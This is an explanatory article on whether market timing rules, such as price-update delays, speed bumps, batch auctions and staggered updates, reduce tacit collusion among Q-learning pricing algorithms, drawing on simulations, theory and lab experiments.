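# Can timing rules and deliberate delays keep learning agents from colluding?

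## What is a timing rule, and what harm is it meant to prevent?

Many sellers on online marketplaces let software set their prices. A program checks what rivals charge, picks a price, records what it earned and repeats the process, sometimes within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. According to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), outside firms also offer less sophisticated sellers on such platforms software that learns from its own results.

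Suppose two such shops sell similar kettles, and the first shop's program cuts its price. The second shop's program detects the cut within seconds and matches it, so the first shop gains almost no extra customers. After this happens enough times, both programs may learn to keep their prices high. Buyers then pay more than they would if the shops competed, even though nobody agreed to keep prices high.

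The platform that carries both shops' prices could hold every new price for an hour before it takes effect, accept only one change a day, or hide each shop's price from the other until the evening. These are all timing rules, which are rules of a market or platform that fix when actions take effect, how often agents may take them, or when agents see the results. The one-hour hold affects the reaction lag, the time between one agent's move and the first moment at which a rival's response takes effect. Platforms have the power to set such rules. On Amazon, sellers change their prices through the platform's own programming interface, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) treats how closely sellers' updates are synchronized as a choice for the platform's designer.

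How much good a wait would do depends on what was holding the price up.

### Competitive price, monopoly price and the collusion index

Most of the simulations use one small artificial market, which Calvano and colleagues made standard. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. A unit costs 1 to make, and the first firm's sales depend on both prices:

$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

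Its profit is its margin times its sales, $(p_1-1)\,q_1$.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only its own. If the two firms meet for a single round, both charge about 1.473 in equilibrium, which is the competitive price. It is above cost because some buyers prefer one product to the other and will pay a little more for it. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.925. Each firm earns roughly 0.223 a round at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

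Firms that compete for only one round can't sustain the monopoly price. If one firm charges 1.925, the other does best by dropping its price to about 1.66, where it earns 0.41 and leaves its rival with 0.20. In a repeated game, where the same firms meet round after round and can base today's price on yesterday's, undercutting can also reduce later profits. The undercutting firm gains about 0.07 once. If its rival then switches permanently to the competitive price, the undercutting firm earns about 0.11 less in every later round than it would have at the monopoly price.

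The usual measure of how far prices have risen is the collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms capture:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^{N}$ is the profit at the competitive price, and $\pi^{M}$ is the profit at the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322, and the index is (0.322 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.87.

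Some studies compute the index from prices instead of profits, which makes a large difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in this market and found an average price of about 1.775 and an index of 0.67. Calvano and colleagues, who used profits, found values between 0.70 and 0.90. The two results are closer than they look because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. Firms that have moved two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price already earn most of the extra profit.

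### How a Q-learning program sets a price

Nearly all of this work uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation and updates those estimates from experience. Researchers like it because it is simple enough to analyze. It is unclear how many real shops use it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* points to evidence that companies do, while *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that the method is particularly widespread in pricing.

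The program keeps a table of values. In the standard market it can choose among 15 prices, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates what the firm will earn, now and later, if it charges that price in that situation and chooses well afterwards. After every round the program revises the single entry it has just used:

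$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

In this formula, $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the round's profit and $s'$ the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\delta$ sets how much the future counts. If $\alpha$ = 0.15, $\delta$ = 0.95, the current entry is 6.00, the round's profit is 0.32 and the best entry in the next situation is 6.20, the new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

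A program that always picked the price with the highest entry would never learn about the others. So with some probability it picks a price at random, which is called exploration. Calvano and colleagues started with purely random choices and gradually reduced this probability towards zero.

The discount factor applies to each update, regardless of how long the update takes. At 0.95, a payoff ten updates away counts for about 60% of its face value, whether those updates take ten minutes or ten days. If a platform slows down a program with a fixed discount factor, the program therefore still gives that payoff the same weight. A firm that discounts by calendar time would give it less weight, and a simulation that holds the factor constant omits this difference.

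Learning also takes longer in slow markets. With typical settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 rounds to settle, though prices began to climb much sooner. That many rounds would take several years at one every few minutes, and more than two thousand years at one a day. Firms can train their programs in simulation beforehand, but what the programs learn there carries over only partly. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

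### Two routes to a high price

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever its cause. Tacit collusion is the narrower case in which firms sustain such prices without agreement or communication, because each firm's conduct deters the others from undercutting. Firms usually do this through a reward-punishment scheme, in which rivals respond to a price cut with cuts of their own and prices then return to the high level. The literature uses these terms loosely, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* explicitly applies "algorithmic collusion" to high prices of any origin. The collusion index is based only on profits, so it can't distinguish tacit collusion from other causes of supracompetitive prices.

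Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by waiting until a pair of programs had settled, then forcing one to cut its price for a single round. The rival's price dropped too, and both prices climbed back over the following rounds, but the cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. In another test, they lowered the discount factor so that the programs gave less weight to future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, the index had fallen from over 0.80 to 0.16, as one would expect if expected later losses kept prices up.

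Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test and got the same drop and return. They then froze the programs and found that a forced price *rise* set off the same drop as a cut. In nine pairs out of ten, the two tables led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have returned whatever had disturbed them. A single-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as before, but a firm that planned its whole sequence of prices against its partner's frozen table would have gained 17.5% on average. They argue that prices stay high because, once exploration has faded, neither program tries the profitable deviation.

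This evidence comes from one market and one simple kind of learner, and the finding that a crude price cut does not pay still stands. But it matters a good deal for timing rules, because delaying retaliation removes a support for high prices only if retaliation was keeping them high. If prices are high because no agent tests them, a delay has to work some other way, most plausibly by disrupting the learning itself.

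The other route does not require a program to observe its rival. A stateless learner keeps one value estimate for each price and does not condition its choice on what its rivals did, so it cannot punish them. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how two such learners can still keep prices high. Suppose both are charging a high price and each could charge a low one instead. One program tries the low price at random, earns more and switches. The other soon does the same. Both then earn little, and their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price barely change, because they seldom try it, and so still reflect what it earned when both charged it. Eventually the low price looks worse than the high one to both programs at nearly the same time, and both go back up. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.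 It disappears if a program revises its estimates for all prices at the same speed, including those it did not charge.

How common this is depends on the learner's design. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied bandit algorithms, which track only the average payoff of each of their own actions. Identical learners with no randomness always ended at the high price. Those that kept exploring at a steady rate never did in the long run, and those whose exploration faded sometimes did. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) likewise proves that high prices among memoryless Q-learners result from insufficient learning and eventually vanish, though buyers may still be harmed before then. However, the memoryless programs that Calvano and colleagues tested made only modest gains in the first place.

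### The kinds of timing rule

Several well-known timing rules come from stock exchanges. Most exchanges use a continuous order book, which holds standing offers to buy and sell and processes orders one by one as they arrive. It ranks offers by price and, at the same price, puts the earliest first. A trader whose order arrives a few millionths of a second before another's can therefore take all of a good offer.

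A speed bump is a deliberate delay in processing orders. A symmetric speed bump applies to every order. For example, the American exchange IEX holds all incoming orders for 350 microseconds (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). An asymmetric one exempts some orders. An exchange might delay incoming trades but process cancellations immediately, which gives a firm time to withdraw an outdated offer before anyone can trade on it. A random delay varies in length by chance. A shopping platform could release each new price at an unpredictable moment, and Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that this kind of randomness in update times could reduce collusion.

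A batch auction goes further by ignoring when orders arrive within an interval. It collects them and clears them together at one price. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran its market this way until 2020. It shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014.

Other rules limit how often prices may move. Under Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, in force since 2001, petrol stations change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Since April 2026, German filling stations may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time, as Rhein-Zeitung's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reports. The price cap that Germany will introduce on 1 January 2027, described in The News International's *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027* (2026), is not a timing rule because it limits how high prices may go rather than when or how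 often they may change.

Finally, a platform can slow down the information that programs receive without restricting the programs' actions. Conjeaud and colleagues compare programs that see a rival's current price with programs that see only the rival's average price since their own last update, and recommend that platforms publish averages.

FuelWatch and batch auctions make agents update synchronously, meaning they revise their actions at the same moments, while random delays make updating asynchronous. Spontaneous coupling relies on both programs going back up together, so among stateless learners, a rule that synchronizes updates could encourage collusion, while one that staggers them could help prevent it.

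### A race for speed is a different harm

Exchanges adopted speed bumps to prevent latency arbitrage, not collusion. Latency arbitrage is the profit from trading on public news before slower traders can change their quotes. When news changes the value of a share, every standing offer is out of date, and the first trader to reach the exchange can trade at the old price. Aldridge describes the resulting race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that stays slow while its rival buys faster equipment loses money to that rival, so both pay for the equipment and neither ends up ahead. Firms that post offers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which costs ordinary investors money.

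The race and tacit collusion are both harmful equilibria, meaning stable patterns of behaviour that no agent abandons on its own and that leave outsiders, or the group as a whole, worse off than an available alternative would. They have little else in common. In the race, firms compete too hard over something of no use to anyone else, while in collusion they compete too little over price and profit from it.

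A rule that reduces the advantage of speed may not prevent collusion. Suppose two trading programs have both settled on a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. A batch auction removes any reward for arriving a microsecond early, but both programs can still read the last result and choose the same wide gap again. The auction also makes them choose at the same moments, as the programs of Calvano and colleagues did when they learned to keep prices high. Evidence that an exchange's speed bump has reduced latency arbitrage therefore doesn't show whether its traders collude.

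## When does slowing reactions make collusion harder?

If a timing rule delays rivals' response to a price cut, the firm that cut its price earns extra profit for longer, and the later punishment deters it less. Delay therefore makes tacit collusion harder, at least when firms can see exactly what their rivals charge. But patient firms can keep colluding despite delays of years, and when firms can only guess what their rivals did, a delay may even help them collude.

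### How long the lag has to be

Suppose a firm earns profit at a rate of $m$ while everyone colludes, $d$ while it undercuts rivals that have not yet responded, and $n$ once collusion has collapsed for good, with $d > m > n$. It discounts at a rate of $r$ per year, so a euro that arrives in $t$ years is worth $e^{-rt}$ today. Call the reaction lag $L$. Colluding for ever is worth $m/r$. Undercutting brings in $d$ until time $L$ and $n$ from then on, which is worth

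$$\frac{d\,(1-e^{-rL})+n\,e^{-rL}}{r}$$

Colluding is at least as profitable if

$$e^{-rL}\;\ge\;\frac{d-m}{d-n}$$

The left side is the weight the firm gives to profit at the moment the punishment starts, and it shrinks as the lag grows. The right side is what the firm gains by undercutting, divided by how far its profit drops when its rivals respond.

The condition is simplest for $N$ firms selling identical goods. A firm that undercuts by a cent takes the whole market, so $m = d/N$. After the collapse everyone sells at cost, so $n = 0$. The right side becomes $1 - 1/N$, and the longest lag that collusion can survive is

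$$L=\frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$$

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same threshold in rounds instead of years. If two firms must keep each price for $T$ rounds, they can collude only if their discount factor per round is at least $(1/2)^{1/T}$, which approaches 1 as $T$ grows.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, two firms can collude unless the lag exceeds about 6.9 years, and ten firms can unless it exceeds about 1.05 years. The formula also gives the largest group that could collude under a given delay. If every response took a day, the limit would be about 3,650 firms. With the 350-microsecond delay that the exchange IEX uses, the limit would be about 900 billion, so a delay that short is irrelevant to whether patient firms can collude.

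Firms with slightly different products can tolerate even longer lags, because undercutting wins them only some of their rivals' customers. In the standard two-firm market from Calvano and colleagues, $m$ is 0.337, $d$ is about 0.41 and $n$ is 0.223. The right side is then about 0.39 instead of 0.5, and the longest tolerable lag is more than nine years. When the rival responds one round later, 0.39 is also the lowest discount factor at which this scheme works. This fits the simulations reasonably well, since little collusion remained in them at a discount factor of 0.35.

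Meeting the condition only makes collusion possible. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economists can list the equilibria of such a market but can't predict which one the firms will reach. The derivation also assumes that rivals respond only after the cut takes effect. If a platform holds each new price for a day but displays it immediately, rivals can submit matching cuts during the hold. Their prices then change soon after the first firm's, so the rule has very little effect.

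### Delay as a learning program counts it

A Q-learning program discounts future profits with each update, so the delay needed to prevent collusion should be measured in updates. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, collusion between two firms with identical goods survives if $0.95^k \ge 1/2$, where $k$ is the number of updates between a price cut and the punishment. Since $0.95^{13}$ is 0.513 and $0.95^{14}$ is 0.488, the punishment must come at least 14 updates after the cut for collusion to fail. With ten firms, three updates are enough. In the standard two-firm market, it would take 19.

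Suppose a platform lets the programs act once a day instead of once a minute. The rival still responds at the next update, so $k$ is still 1. Each round now brings in a day's profit, which multiplies every entry in a program's table by the same number without changing how the prices rank. If demand stays the same from day to day, the programs should learn the same prices, only later.

A rule meant to weaken punishment therefore has to put more updates between a price cut and the response. A platform could let programs choose a price every hour but keep each choice hidden and inactive for 14 hours. That would also distort what the programs learn, because the profit a program recorded in any hour would come from a price it had chosen 14 hours earlier. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that fading exploration, not fear of punishment, keeps prices high, this side effect could matter more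 than the delay in punishment.

### Short-lived relationships

So far the firms have expected to face each other indefinitely. If their relationship could end at any moment for unrelated reasons, they have less future profit to lose. An ending that arrives at an average rate of $h$ per year works like extra discounting, so $r + h$ replaces $r$ in the formula. The longest lag that collusion can survive then falls sharply:

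| Expected length of the relationship | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite | 6.9 years | 1.05 years |
| One month | 21 days | 3.2 days |
| One day | 17 hours | 2.5 hours |
| One hour | 42 minutes | 6 minutes |

For two firms, the reaction lag has to reach about 70% of the relationship's expected length to deter collusion. A speed bump of 350 microseconds would therefore only deter two trading programs expected to interact for half a millisecond or less. Programs that meet in the same market every day interact for far longer, so it would not deter them.

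Ivaldi and colleagues describe other conditions that make future profits count for less. If a newcomer enters with probability $\mu$ each round and competes away that round's profit, the discount factor two firms need to collude rises from 1/2 to $1/(2-\mu)$, or 0.67 when $\mu$ is one half. If the market instead shrinks by a fifth every round, they need 0.625. A delay that would not prevent collusion in a stable, closed market could therefore prevent it in one that is shrinking or easy to enter.

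A large buyer can also slow its suppliers' reactions directly by combining its purchases into fewer, larger orders. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk. A supplier that undercuts its rivals wins a bigger order, and they wait longer for the next auction in which they could retaliate. A shopping platform couldn't easily copy this, because its customers buy when they like.

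### People playing in nearly continuous time

In the early 1990s American airlines began using a computer system called ATPCO, which let them change fares quickly and watch each other's. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep fares high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) starts from that case and tests in the lab whether fast reactions encourage cooperation.

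One experiment paired students anonymously for 60 seconds at a time in a prisoner's dilemma. While both cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10. A student who defected alone earned 14 or 18, depending on the version, and the partner earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8. Cooperating corresponds to keeping a price high, and defecting to undercutting. In one treatment, students could switch at any moment and saw their partner's choice almost immediately. A second treatment divided the minute into eight blocks of 7.5 seconds and revealed the partner's choice only at the end of each block. In a third, students saw nothing until the minute was over.

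The median pair spent 89% of the time in mutual cooperation when players could switch freely, 25% with eight blocks and none with a single block. The payoffs mattered much more when reactions were slow. In the version with the strongest temptation and the mildest punishment, the median was 81% with free switching and zero with eight blocks. In later sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of blocks from two to 60. Cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the blocks got shorter, and one-second blocks nearly matched free switching.

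Standard theory predicts no cooperation here, because everyone knows when the game ends. There is no reason to cooperate at the last moment, so there is none just before it, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the result by how little a player can lose by cooperating when reactions are fast. A player who cooperates until the partner defects loses at most $(x+y-10)\tau$ points compared with the best possible strategy, where $x$ is the payoff from defecting alone, $y$ the payoff when both defect, and $\tau$ the reaction lag as a share of the game. The median student responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the game, so with $x = 14$ and $y = 4$ the maximum loss is 0.08 points out of about 10. With blocks of 7.5 seconds, it is a full point.

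If players tolerate losses of this size, Friedman and Oprea predict a median cooperation rate of

$$1-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,x\,\tau}{10-y}$$

For the four sets of payoffs in the eight-block treatment, the formula predicts cooperation rates of 59%, 47%, zero and zero, and the students' actual rates were 75%, 50%, zero and zero. By the same formula, a lag of about five seconds would end cooperation under the payoffs that make it hardest, and a lag of about 18 seconds would end it under those that make it easiest. Friedman and Oprea picked one family of approximate equilibria out of many, so the good fit is encouraging but not decisive. Still, the lags needed to end cooperation are large fractions of a one-minute relationship, much as in the table above.

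*Time horizon and cooperation in continuous time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) compared games that ended at a known time with games that ended at random. There were four versions, with fixed or random endings and a length of 20 or 60 seconds, and 48 people were assigned to each. Cooperation was easier to sustain when the ending was fixed, the reverse of what earlier experiments with separate rounds had found. Players did defect near a known ending, but they learned to defect later, and a simple model of learning from rewards was consistent with their behaviour. The lag condition is a poor guide to how often people actually cooperate, since it requires that the game could always continue and so would have favoured the random endings.

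### When firms cannot see who cheated

All these players knew what their partner had done, but many firms don't know what their rivals have done. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example in which two firms see only their own sales, and demand vanishes in some periods. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it. To deter cheating, the firms have to start a price war after every such period, even when nobody cheated. If demand vanishes with probability $\mu$, even a permanent price war deters cheating only when the discount factor is at least $1/(2(1-\mu))$. This threshold exceeds 1 when demand vanishes more than half the time, so no price war can then deter cheating, however patient the firms are.

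*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that noise of this kind can reverse the effect of delay. It separated three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter wait before partners learn the results. With perfect monitoring, all three are equivalent. With noisy monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shorter periods and faster reports can hurt it. Slower reports let the partners judge a batch of evidence at once. They also prevent either partner from learning halfway through that the batch is going well and that it can safely slack off.

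Their model is a prisoner's dilemma in which both partners follow the same strategy and signals arrive at random moments. If signals are bad news, meaning they arrive more often when someone cheats, the partners can punish when one arrives, and some cooperation survives even when they act very often. If signals are good news, the partners have to punish when none arrives. In a very short period a signal almost never arrives, so cooperation fails.

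Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, reached a starker result for two firms that choose how much to produce. It rests on three assumptions:

- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden revealing events.
- The firms can respond to it quickly.
- What they observe depends only on their combined output, so it can't reveal which of them cheated.

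As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the most the firms can earn falls to the competitive level. This holds even if they can treat each other unequally or pay each other compensation.

Their numerical example helps show why. Production is free, and the average price is 1 minus total output. When two firms collude, each produces a quarter and the price averages 0.50. If one cheats, its most profitable output is three eighths, which lowers the average price to 0.375. Random shocks give the yearly average price a standard deviation of 0.03, so the drop is easy to detect over a year. It is very hard to detect over a day, because the daily average has a standard deviation of about 0.57.

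Colluding firms that make decisions every day need a reason not to cheat on any given day, so they have to start price wars based on very weak daily evidence. Many of these wars are false alarms. As periods get shorter, the chance of a false alarm in each one falls no faster than roughly the square root of the period's length. Making periods a quarter as long therefore cuts that chance by half at most, but there are four times as many periods, so the number of false alarms over a year at least doubles. As the length of a period approaches zero, the price wars wipe out all the gains from collusion.

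The firms might try to ignore daily prices and judge each other only once a year. But a firm that saw high prices in the spring would know that a price war was unlikely and would start to overproduce. After a run of low prices, it would expect its rival to share the burden of cutting back. Each firm anticipates this and overproduces from the start. A timing rule that fixed output for a year would help the firms collude by preventing these mid-year changes.

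At an interest rate of 10%, each firm would earn 12.5% more under full collusion than under competition. If the firms could change their output 100 times a year, they could gain at most about 1.5% over competition. Limiting them to one decision a year would make much more collusion possible. Collusion is easiest at some intermediate speed, because beyond some point further delay lets a firm profit from cheating for too long before anyone can respond.

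The cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an animal-feed additive, seems to have run into this problem. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount that its members first agreed on a target price, which failed because nobody could prove who was overproducing. They then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. The monthly figures pooled the evidence and showed who had cheated. This was an explicit conspiracy, but it shows that colluding firms may need such an arrangement when the market price is their only evidence.

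An experiment supports part of the theory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had participants repeatedly choose quantities while seeing only a noisy price, and varied how long participants had to wait before changing their output. When the price was noisy, being able to react quickly no longer helped participants collude.

This reversal is unlikely on a shopping site that displays every seller's price, since a rival can see the cut and who made it. The programs in the standard simulations have the same information. The risk is greater where traders have to infer what others are doing from a shared, fluctuating price, as they often do in anonymous markets. The reversal also complicates the advice to publish prices late. Ivaldi and colleagues note that even detailed figures may be of little use to colluding firms if they arrive after a long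 delay. But if the figures are noisy and the firms are patient, the delay could help them collude.

### Taking turns

Timing rules also affect the order in which firms move. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, Maskin and Tirole analysed two firms that sell identical goods and take turns setting prices, so each price stays fixed while the rival replies. They assumed that a firm responds only to the rival's current price, not to how it came about. Even so, two very different pricing patterns can arise in the same market.

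In their example production is free, and the firms can charge 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The firms' combined profits at these prices are proportional to 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0, so the monopoly price is 1/2. In the first pattern both firms stay there and earn 4.5 each per period. If one cuts its price to 1/3, it earns 8, but the rival then cuts to 1/6 and takes every customer. The first firm's best response is equivalent to going back up to 1/2 and waiting another period for the rival to follow. Over the three periods it earns 8 instead of 13.5. Economists call this a kinked demand curve, because rivals match price cuts but not price rises.

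The second pattern is an Edgeworth cycle, in which prices repeatedly fall in small steps and then jump. The firms start at a price of 5/6 and undercut each other one step at a time until the price reaches zero. Each firm undercuts because it expects its rival to undercut anyway. At zero, each wants the other to raise its price first, because the first to do so loses a turn's sales. Eventually one jumps back to 5/6 and the undercutting starts again.

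Neither pattern is truly competitive. Maskin and Tirole prove that if firms are patient and can vary their prices finely, a stable price must yield at least four sevenths of the monopoly profit. In a cycle that treats both firms alike, average profit is at least half the monopoly profit, so a market that looks like a constant price war can still be expensive for buyers. In *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, Noel (2004) searched for such cycles by computer and found them in many other settings, including markets with three firms, different products or limited capacity.

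When two firms like these set prices simultaneously, neither has a standing price to respond to. If they also ignore the past, they compete the price down to cost. This suggests that a rule making firms take turns could raise prices, and a rule making them move together could lower them. Maskin and Tirole also find that firms free to choose when to move end up alternating.

That argument for simultaneous moves depends heavily on firms ignoring the past. If firms remember it, those that move simultaneously can also punish each other, and the lag condition applies to them too. Ghidoni and Suetens note in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* that cooperation in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma is possible under the same conditions whether players move in turn or simultaneously. Taking turns removes one source of doubt, however, because the second player knows what the first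 has done.

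## Do learning algorithms collude less when they update at different times?

In simulations, learning algorithms collude less when they update at different times, provided they can't observe their rivals' current prices. Algorithms that observe nothing about their rivals end up charging close to the competitive price when their updates are staggered. Algorithms that observe a rival's current price keep colluding whether they update simultaneously, in turns or at random times.

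### Moving together and taking turns

Calvano and colleagues had their programs set prices simultaneously. In their main setting, the collusion index averaged 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. In 28% of the two-firm runs, both programs settled on the same constant price, and in 37% each settled on a different constant price. In the rest, prices cycled, usually repeating every two rounds.

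Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, argued that real programs are unlikely to change their prices at exactly the same time. Klein therefore had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices in Maskin and Tirole's market, which has identical goods and seven possible prices. Each program saw only its rival's standing price, so its table had 49 entries instead of 3,375. In 667 of 1,000 runs the programs reached a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could have earned more against the other's learned behaviour. In 241 of those runs they reached the monopoly price. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in these 241 runs, a price war followed, that program lost money overall, and prices returned to the monopoly level within a few periods.

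With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run reached an equilibrium. Most ended in Edgeworth cycles, but average profits stayed above the benchmark. The same program always raised its price first and lost profit by doing so, while the other gained from the increase without that loss.

Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, repeated Klein's seven-price simulation and sorted the 1,000 runs by where they ended:

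| Outcome | Share of runs | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 |
| Edgeworth cycle | 29.5% | 0.094 |
| Both firms charge 1/2, the monopoly price | 25.2% | 0.125 |
| Both firms charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 |

The average profit across all runs was 0.109. Klein's competitive benchmark, the profit in the most competitive possible cycle, is about 0.061, so the average lies three quarters of the way from there to the monopoly profit. But only a quarter of the runs reached the monopoly price, and the average profit is a poor guide to what buyers paid. Siegieda warns that prices in the cycles averaged close to the monopoly level, but with identical goods everyone buys from the cheaper firm. The lower of the two prices averaged only 0.30 in the cycles, so buyers did slightly better in them than when both firms charged 1/3.

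The prices the programs settled on depended heavily on what they could remember. When Siegieda removed one program's memory, 74% of runs settled at a price of 1/6, where profits are barely above the benchmark. When one program remembered its own last price as well as its rival's, 51% of runs reached the monopoly price.

Comparing Klein's simulations with those of Calvano and colleagues can't isolate the effect of timing, because the simulations also differ in their products, their price lists and what the programs know. Calvano and colleagues point out that taking turns commits each firm to its price for two periods, which may itself help firms coordinate.

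### Random update times

Conjeaud and colleagues varied only the timing of updates, keeping the standard market in which two programs compete. Each program has a Poisson clock, which goes off at random moments but at a steady average rate. When one program's clock goes off, that program updates, and the other updates at the same moment with probability $q$. The programs always update together at $q=1$ and never do at $q=0$. The share of a program's updates that coincide with its rival's is $2q/(1+q)$, so at $q=0.5$ two thirds of its updates are simultaneous.

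Whatever the value of $q$, the rival's next update comes, on average, one ordinary updating interval after a price cut. That lag would have to reach 19 updates to make collusion unprofitable in this market, so any sizeable effect of $q$ must come from how the programs learn or what they know when they update.

### Programs that see nothing of their rivals

Conjeaud and colleagues first tested stateless learners that chose among 20 prices and explored at a constant rate, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Because the list of prices is limited, several pairs of prices are Nash equilibria of a single round, and the most profitable pair has a collusion index of 0.043. The researchers counted any lower index as non-collusive. At every exploration rate, the index rose with $q$ and was close to the competitive level at $q=0$.

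The effect of exploration was less regular. More exploration lowered the index at first, as Banchio and Mantegazza had found, but a lot of it raised the index again. That rise comes from random choice, not collusion. Most of the available prices are above the competitive one, so a program that often picks at random often picks a high price. By the market's profit formula, two programs that always chose at random would have an index of about 0.4.

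A version of the market with only two prices shows why separate updates prevent a return to high prices. Each program can charge either the monopoly price of 1.925 or the competitive price of 1.473. Each earns 0.337 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the program with the lower price earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. The programs ignore future profits and have a learning rate of 0.1. Both currently charge the low price, which each values at 0.305, compared with 0.300 for the high price.

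If both programs update at the same time, one more round at the low price reduces their estimates for it to 0.9 × 0.305 + 0.1 × 0.223, or about 0.297. That is below their estimate of 0.300 for the high price, so they switch to the high price together. Each then earns 0.337, which raises its estimate for the high price to about 0.304, and both keep charging it.

If they update separately, the first program to update reaches the same result and raises its price alone. It now earns only 0.118. If nothing changes before its next update, its estimate for the high price falls to about 0.282, and it cuts its price again. Meanwhile, the second program earns 0.368 at the low price. If the first program's price was up for more than about a fifth of the time since the second program's last update, the second program's estimate is still higher for the low price than for the high one, so it keeps its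 price low. It can therefore follow the first program's rise only if it happens to update soon afterwards.

Conjeaud and colleagues observed this in a two-price simulation. They let the programs update together 100,000 times, then set $q$ to 0. They also made the programs explore 20% of the time to speed up the changes. Before the switch, the programs alternated between phases of high and low prices. Afterwards, their estimates for both prices fell steadily, and they ended up charging the low price most of the time. This was a single illustrative run, but it agrees with the averages from the 20-price market.

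A platform could also prevent spontaneous coupling without changing when programs update. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the coupling disappears if a market's designer gives the programs enough feedback. A shopping platform might tell each seller's program roughly what it would have earned at other prices, so that its estimates for those prices stay up to date. In their model of auctions for search advertising, the same coupling led programs to divide the keywords among themselves.

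The word "asynchronous" has a second meaning in this literature, and confusing the two can reverse the apparent conclusion. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes traced collusion among stateless learners to "asynchronous updating", meaning that a program revises only its estimate for the action it has just taken. All the programs of Conjeaud and colleagues are asynchronous in that sense, even at $q=1$. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that this kind of asynchrony supports high prices, which is compatible with Conjeaud and colleagues' finding that separate update times undermine them.

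### Programs that see their rivals' prices

Conjeaud and colleagues then gave each program information about its rival's prices, in one of two ways. In the first version, a program receives its rival's current price when it updates. In the second, it receives the rival's average price since its own last update, rounded to the nearest price on the list. The versions are identical at $q=1$, because the rival's price never changes between updates.

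At $q=0$ they differ. Suppose a rival charges 1.80 for four fifths of the interval and then cuts its price to 1.50. A program given the current price can respond to the 1.50, but a program given the average gets 1.74, which could also result from a small cut made much earlier. The rival also updates an unpredictable number of times between two of the program's own updates: not at all half the time, once a quarter of the time, and more than once otherwise. This makes it hard for a program to learn a consistent response to a price cut.

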